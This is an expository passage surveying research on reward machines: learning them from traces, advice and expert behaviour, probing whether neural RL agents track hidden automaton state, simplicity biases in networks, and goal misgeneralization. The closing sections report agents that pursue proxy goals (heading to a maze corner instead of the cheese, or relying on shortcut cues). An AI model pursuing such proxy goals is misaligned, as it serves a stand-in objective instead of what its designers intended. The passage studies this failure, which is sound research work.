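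Advice can also settle questions that the training environment leaves open. For the locked door, a person might advise that a reward requires the key at some point. This eliminates the one-state proxy, which rewards d on its own, and the rule that counts a failed attempt as picking up the key, which rewards d, d. Only the true rule remains of the three, before anyone moves a wall.

Incorrect advice can cause the same two kinds of error as an incorrect machine. Neider and colleagues report that AdvisoRL quickly eliminated wrong advice in their experiments. But if someone advises the agent in the mail task that only office visits can earn a reward, the one-state machine is compatible with that advice. The agent then stays at the office and may never collect the trace that would refute the advice or the machine.

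### What an expert's behaviour reveals

An agent could also learn from an expert that already knows the rule. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out how much of a reward machine the expert's behaviour reveals. Their learner is given how the environment works and how often the expert takes each action in each cell after each sequence of labels, but not the rewards. The expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often.

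If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. The learner collects all such pairs up to some history length and uses a satisfiability solver to find the smallest set of states and transitions in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. The learner then looks for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

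Histories of length |S|·u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. As with the shorter bound on JIRP's episodes, this is because there are at most |S|·u² combinations of an environment state and two machine states, and a history that repeats a combination can be shortened.

In the examples of Shehab and colleagues, much shorter histories were enough.

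| Task | Environment states | Length in the theorem | Length used | Machines found, ignoring names of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | the true one |
| The same, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | the true one |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | the true one |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 960 | 8 | many with four states, one with three |

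The patroller has to cross the hallway between rooms, so reaching the last machine state takes a history of five labels instead of three.

The true machine for the last task has four states. After success, the expert earns 1 at every step for ever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, its actions no longer affect its rewards, so it acts at random. Because it behaves the same way after success and failure, the smallest machine merges the two states. The solver found more than 1,000 four-state solutions, including copies that differ only in state names, and there was no way to choose among them from the expert's behaviour.

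Shehab and colleagues therefore guarantee a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that it leads to the same behaviour in the same environment, which is a weaker result than finding the true rule. In the original building with the key, the true machine and the one-state proxy give identical rewards on every attainable sequence, so an expert would behave the same way under both. After the builder has opened the gap, the expert's behaviour would reveal the difference, because the expert would still go round by the key.

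The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues selects which ones to examine, even though its learner has the harder job of also working out the labels. The learner begins with all candidates that fit the short histories, then looks for pairs of longer histories that some candidates send to the same machine state and others send to different states. The best pair splits the candidates in half. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the learner can discard the candidates that send both to the same state. If the expert behaves the same way, the learner can't discard any, because two different states may call for the same action.

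In the version of the four-room patrol without a hallway, 1,152 candidates fitted the histories of length six. The learner then examined up to 250 pairs at each greater length. When it used 200 candidates at a time to choose the pairs, only the true machine remained, apart from renaming, by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. A learner that chose pairs at random still had 378 candidates on average. Storing every pair took about 25 gigabytes of memory at length nine, while storing only the selected pairs took 0.15 gigabytes at length 13. Selecting pairs also roughly halved the running time.

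The result was similar in a warehouse task, where a robot carries goods between two places and avoids a danger zone. With 100 candidates at a time, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12, while random choice had made no useful progress by length 20.

Both methods assume that the learner knows exactly what the expert would do after any attainable history. In practice, the learner would have to estimate this from recordings of the expert. Experts seldom go far from good routes, so the estimates would be least accurate for unusual histories, just as an agent's own traces contain the least data about histories away from its preferred path.

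### Who can answer the questions

All of these methods need a source of answers about situations the agent hasn't visited. The environment can provide answers only for sequences that can occur in it, and a person who knows the rule well enough to answer every query could perhaps have written the machine themselves.

Comparisons and partial advice are a reasonable reply, since someone may know that a door needs a key without being able to write out the whole automaton. A more serious obstacle is that the number of questions can grow beyond what anyone will answer by hand. The table for the coffee task needed ten membership queries with two labels. The same basic procedure would need 171 for another two-state machine with nine labels, and 131,328 with the 256 possible labels of the full office gridworld.

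The agent can ask fewer questions by asking only where plausible machines disagree, as the 2026 method does. It can find those places without a teacher. In the building with the key, it could compare its one-state machine with the two-state machines that fit the same traces and see that they differ on d alone. One question to a person would then rule out the proxy. The agent has to consider machines larger than the smallest one to find this question, so it can act on the smallest machine in the meantime but can't use size to choose what to ask.

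Designers can also make more sequences attainable during training. If some of the training buildings had a gap in the wall, the agent would try the door without the key and correct its machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained on 50 office layouts partly for this reason. This approach works only for variations the designers think of.

After training, an agent could at least notice when it is about to rely on a prediction it has never tested. The machine is a poor guide to this because it merges new histories with familiar ones. When the agent reaches the door without the key, its one-state machine reads d in a state where it has already read d thousands of times. A list of the short label sequences from training would show that no episode had begun with d, and the agent could stop and ask. To do this, JIRP would have to keep more of its record, since it discards every trace that agrees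 with its machine.

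## Whether neural agents trained on reward learn the task's small machine

The agents described so far fit an explicit machine to their traces, but most reinforcement learning agents don't. They use a neural network to choose actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Finding out whether such an agent has learned the rule behind its rewards requires examining both its behaviour and the activity inside its network. Allchin (2026) examined both in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using tasks whose true machine is known.

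### Steering a hidden automaton

In each of Allchin's tasks, a hidden automaton reads one label per step. The agent chooses the label half the time, on average, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the labels, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state, and 0 if not. Training episodes last from 4 to 32 steps.

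In the parity task, the labels are 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even. Two states are enough, one for even and one for odd. An agent that tracks the state always succeeds when the last choice is its own, and half the time when it isn't, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Allchin computes this best rate for every task, working backwards from the last step, and divides the agent's success rate by it. An agent that plays optimally scores 1. Random play succeeds half the time in the parity task, so it scores 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

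Allchin also trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy on new episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A gap near zero means the probe can't recover the state from the activations.

Allchin also tested whether the networks could represent the state at all, by training the same kinds of network with the true state supplied as the correct answer. A GRU, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, learned to identify the state without error, even in episodes four times longer than those in training. So if a GRU trained on reward fails to represent the state, the cause is the training, not the network's capacity.

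### Agents that learn less than a consistent machine

The table shows GRU agents on parity and on a three-state counter, which accepts if the labels form a binary number divisible by 3. A2C is a basic training method, and PPO is a stronger one.

| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Counter: score | Counter: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
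| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Supervised on the true state | – | about 0.46 | – | about 0.60 |

With A2C, the agents did no better than random play on parity, and the probe recovered almost none of the automaton's state. Longer training allowed the agents to solve the counter but made no difference on parity. With PPO, the probe recovered part of the state in both tasks. On the counter, it was 0.34 more accurate than always guessing the most common state. This result is stronger than it looks, because a skilled agent keeps the automaton in a few favourable states, which makes that guess right more often and leaves the probe less room to improve on it.

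The A2C agent on parity still hadn't learned the rule after about 960,000 episodes. An agent that fitted a smallest consistent automaton could identify it from five. The label sequences 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 and 00000 earn 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the true automaton is the only one with at most two states that fits them. The A2C agent had not settled on a machine that was too small, since any two episodes with different rewards refute a rule that treats all episodes alike. A2C only makes actions more likely if they tended to come before a reward, and doesn't require the network to account for every recorded reward.

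Larger counters were harder. For each one, Allchin compared the PPO agent's probe gap with that of a reference agent that was also trained to predict the true state.

| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent's score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Share of the reference probe gap | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

With eleven states, the agent recovered less than a third of what the reference agent did.

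### Why two states can be harder than four

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, though. PPO agents easily learned a four-state task, avoiding three 0s in a row, but had trouble with parity, which has only two states. Allchin traces the difference to whether labels merge states, meaning that a label leads from different states to the same one. In the coffee task, the label c leads to v₁ from either state and o leads to v₀, so the last label alone determines the state. The parity task's machine is a permutation automaton, in which no label merges states, so the agent has to keep count from the start.

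Allchin proposes that rewards carry little information about early choices in such tasks. In the parity task, a single random label after a choice makes even and odd equally likely. If an agent hasn't yet learned to react to the labels, a choice it makes with ten steps to go affects the outcome only if all ten of those steps are the agent's own, a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The last choice does matter, but the right label depends on a count that the agent isn't keeping yet. This explains why learning is slow but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

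Allchin tested the idea on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, training five PPO agents on each. In the table, agents count as recovering the state if the probe's accuracy is, on average over the five runs, at least halfway between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy.

| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, score below 0.85 | State recovered, score at least 0.85 |
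|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A more flexible probe, a small neural network, gave nearly the same classification, as did probing the agents' networks during random play. The agents might also have ignored distinctions they didn't need, so Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best choices at every remaining length. No automaton changed category.

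Most tasks in the reward machine literature are of the easier kind. For example, visiting place A usually leads to the state "has visited A" whether or not the agent has been there before. Allchin also extracted automata from seven records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing. All seven automata merge states, and the agents could learn all of them. However, the probe stayed at chance on the rule for checking the digits of a product barcode, which is a 20-state permutation automaton.

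On the five-state counter, adding a label that leaves the state unchanged also raised the average score, from 0.50 to 0.89, because an agent can use that label to stay in an accepting state. Allchin's agents get only one reward per episode, at the end, so they have less to learn from than an agent that sees a reward after every label, as in the coffee task.

### High reward without the state, and the reverse

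Allchin found that agents rarely got high rewards by a shortcut, without tracking the state. Of the 106 automata whose state the agents failed to recover, only two had average scores of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48.

The opposite failure occurred in a task that requires ending on the labels 1000. The network held the state, with a probe gap of 0.62, but the agent played badly and scored only 0.41. In a similar task, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's choice changed to match. It did so more often than after a random edit in only three of five runs. A probe can therefore find a state that has little influence on what the agent does.

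Testing agents on longer episodes than they were trained on can expose a partial solution. On the three-state counter, Allchin tested PPO agents on episodes of 65 to 128 steps. The GRU scored 0.75 on average, with large differences between runs. A network that saw only the most recent labels scored 0.55, and a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.49, about the same as random play. On the five-state counter, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state at 10% of steps and was noise at the rest. GRU agents with this signal scored 0.90 at training lengths but 0.61 on the longer episodes. GRU agents that also had to predict the signal scored 0.93 at training lengths and 0.80 on the longer episodes.

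The GRU had only about 63,000 weights, so Allchin also tried language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. None of them earned high reward while the probe's accuracy stayed at chance, partly because some of the state could be decoded before reinforcement learning began. On a seven-state counter with eight-step episodes, five of six runs came close to the best possible score. Four of those five then fell below random play, although the state could still be decoded from the two collapsed networks Allchin examined. These models are small by current standards, and Allchin didn't let them write out their reasoning, which they could have used to keep the count.

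### Parity learned from correct answers

Recurrent networks trained on the correct answers can learn parity exactly. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 units on all sequences of up to ten labels, telling it whether each sequence had an odd number of 1s. The network then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 labels.

They also extracted an automaton from the network at each stage of training, counting two label sequences as the same state if they produced the same activations. The automaton first grew into a tree that stored the training sequences separately. Its states then began to merge, and once there were finitely many, the network answered correctly on sequences of every length. This resembles the state-merging algorithm RPNI, except that nobody programmed the merging. If two sequences have similar activations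 and the same correct answers from then on, moving their activations together can be the fastest way to reduce the error.

The final automaton still had far more than two states, because many equivalent states never merged. When van Rossem and Saxe merged these themselves, they got the two-state machine. The network had therefore learned the same rule as the smallest machine, but with more states than it needed. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports a related result, that the extracted automata tended to keep shrinking when training continued after the network had converged.

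Merging also depended on the training set-up. With too little data or large initial weights, the network kept its tree, fitted every training sequence and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 labels. The scale of the initial weights therefore helped determine whether the network found the small rule, although that scale is no evidence of which rule is true.

### Simple by which measure?

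There is good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, but simplicity here isn't measured by the number of states. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven bits as input and output one bit. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and looked at its answers on the other 64, which it could fill in 2⁶⁴ ways. With standard settings, the function the networks found most often was typically simpler than the true one.

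Mingard and colleagues measure a function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs in order and estimating how far the list can be compressed, using a Lempel-Ziv method that looks for repeated patterns. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, but the probability that random weights produce any particular function roughly halves. These effects nearly cancel, so complex functions don't greatly outnumber simple ones among networks with random weights. When they weakened the bias toward simple functions by choosing initial weights from a wider range, the networks learned functions that were more complex and made more errors on simple targets.

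Compressibility and number of states can rank rules differently, as three rules for seven inputs show.

| Output is 1 if | States needed | List of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| the last input is 1 | 2 | 0101 0101 0101 0101 … |
| the first input is 1 | 3 | 64 zeros, then 64 ones |
| the number of 1s is odd | 2 | 0110 1001 1001 0110 … |

The parity rule needs fewer states than the rule about the first input, but its list is harder to compress because it never starts repeating a block. Parity is also a standard hard case for networks that see all their inputs at once. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains that when the answer depends on the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, any learner that relies on averages over the examples needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

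The bias also varies with the network's design. Earlier work found that it comes from the ReLU, a common activation function. Building on this, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that ReLUs are close to ideal for classifying images, but that functions favouring more complex solutions work better on some other tasks, including ones where networks tend to learn shortcuts.

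### When a network gives up the simpler rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a measure closer to training itself, on which a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They predict that a network trained on N examples will use the rule with the lowest value of

cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of describing each answer, given the rule.

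Suppose a shortcut takes 300 fewer bits to describe than the true rule, but describing each answer with it takes 0.1 more bits on average. The shortcut then uses fewer bits in total until there are 3,000 examples. The formula is similar to the score in DISS, which also balances size against fit.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and switched to shape when trained on more. In another version, watermarks on the images predicted the answer well but took many examples to learn. The networks used shape first and switched to the watermarks as the data grew, although the watermarks would be useless in a new setting. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

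An agent that requires an exact fit drops a proxy machine at the first counterexample, whereas a network that follows this formula can keep a shortcut despite many counterexamples, as long as they are a small share of the data. These were supervised tasks, but some reinforcement learning agents behave similarly.

### Which of two fitting goals an agent adopts

Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations show "goal misgeneralization", a term introduced with experiments published in 2022. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence prevents this in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, agents still went for the corner in new mazes until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. A single maze with the cheese elsewhere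 would rule out a machine that rewards the corner, but standard training maximizes average reward, and an agent that ignores 1% of mazes loses at most 1% of its average.

One remedy is to train more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that always runs to the corner falls short only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on them. In the corner task, agents trained with every version of this method learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes had it outside the corner. The method depends on good estimates of the best possible return. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version had poor estimates and did worse than standard training.

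If no training episode separates two goals, as in Brown and Young's work, which goal the agent pursues depends on the network and its history. For an agent trained to reach a red cross, "reward red things" and "reward crosses" are both one-state machines that fit every episode, so size doesn't favour either. In new mazes with other objects, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. This agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, which the agents used.

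Some agents then trained on a second object but continued to value features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two objects could therefore change an agent's final preferences, whereas the smallest machine for a sample doesn't depend on the order of the traces. The effect of order was fairly small overall, since a model that ignored it predicted the preferences almost as well as Brown and Young's best model. They used one type of network and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so other networks may favour different features.
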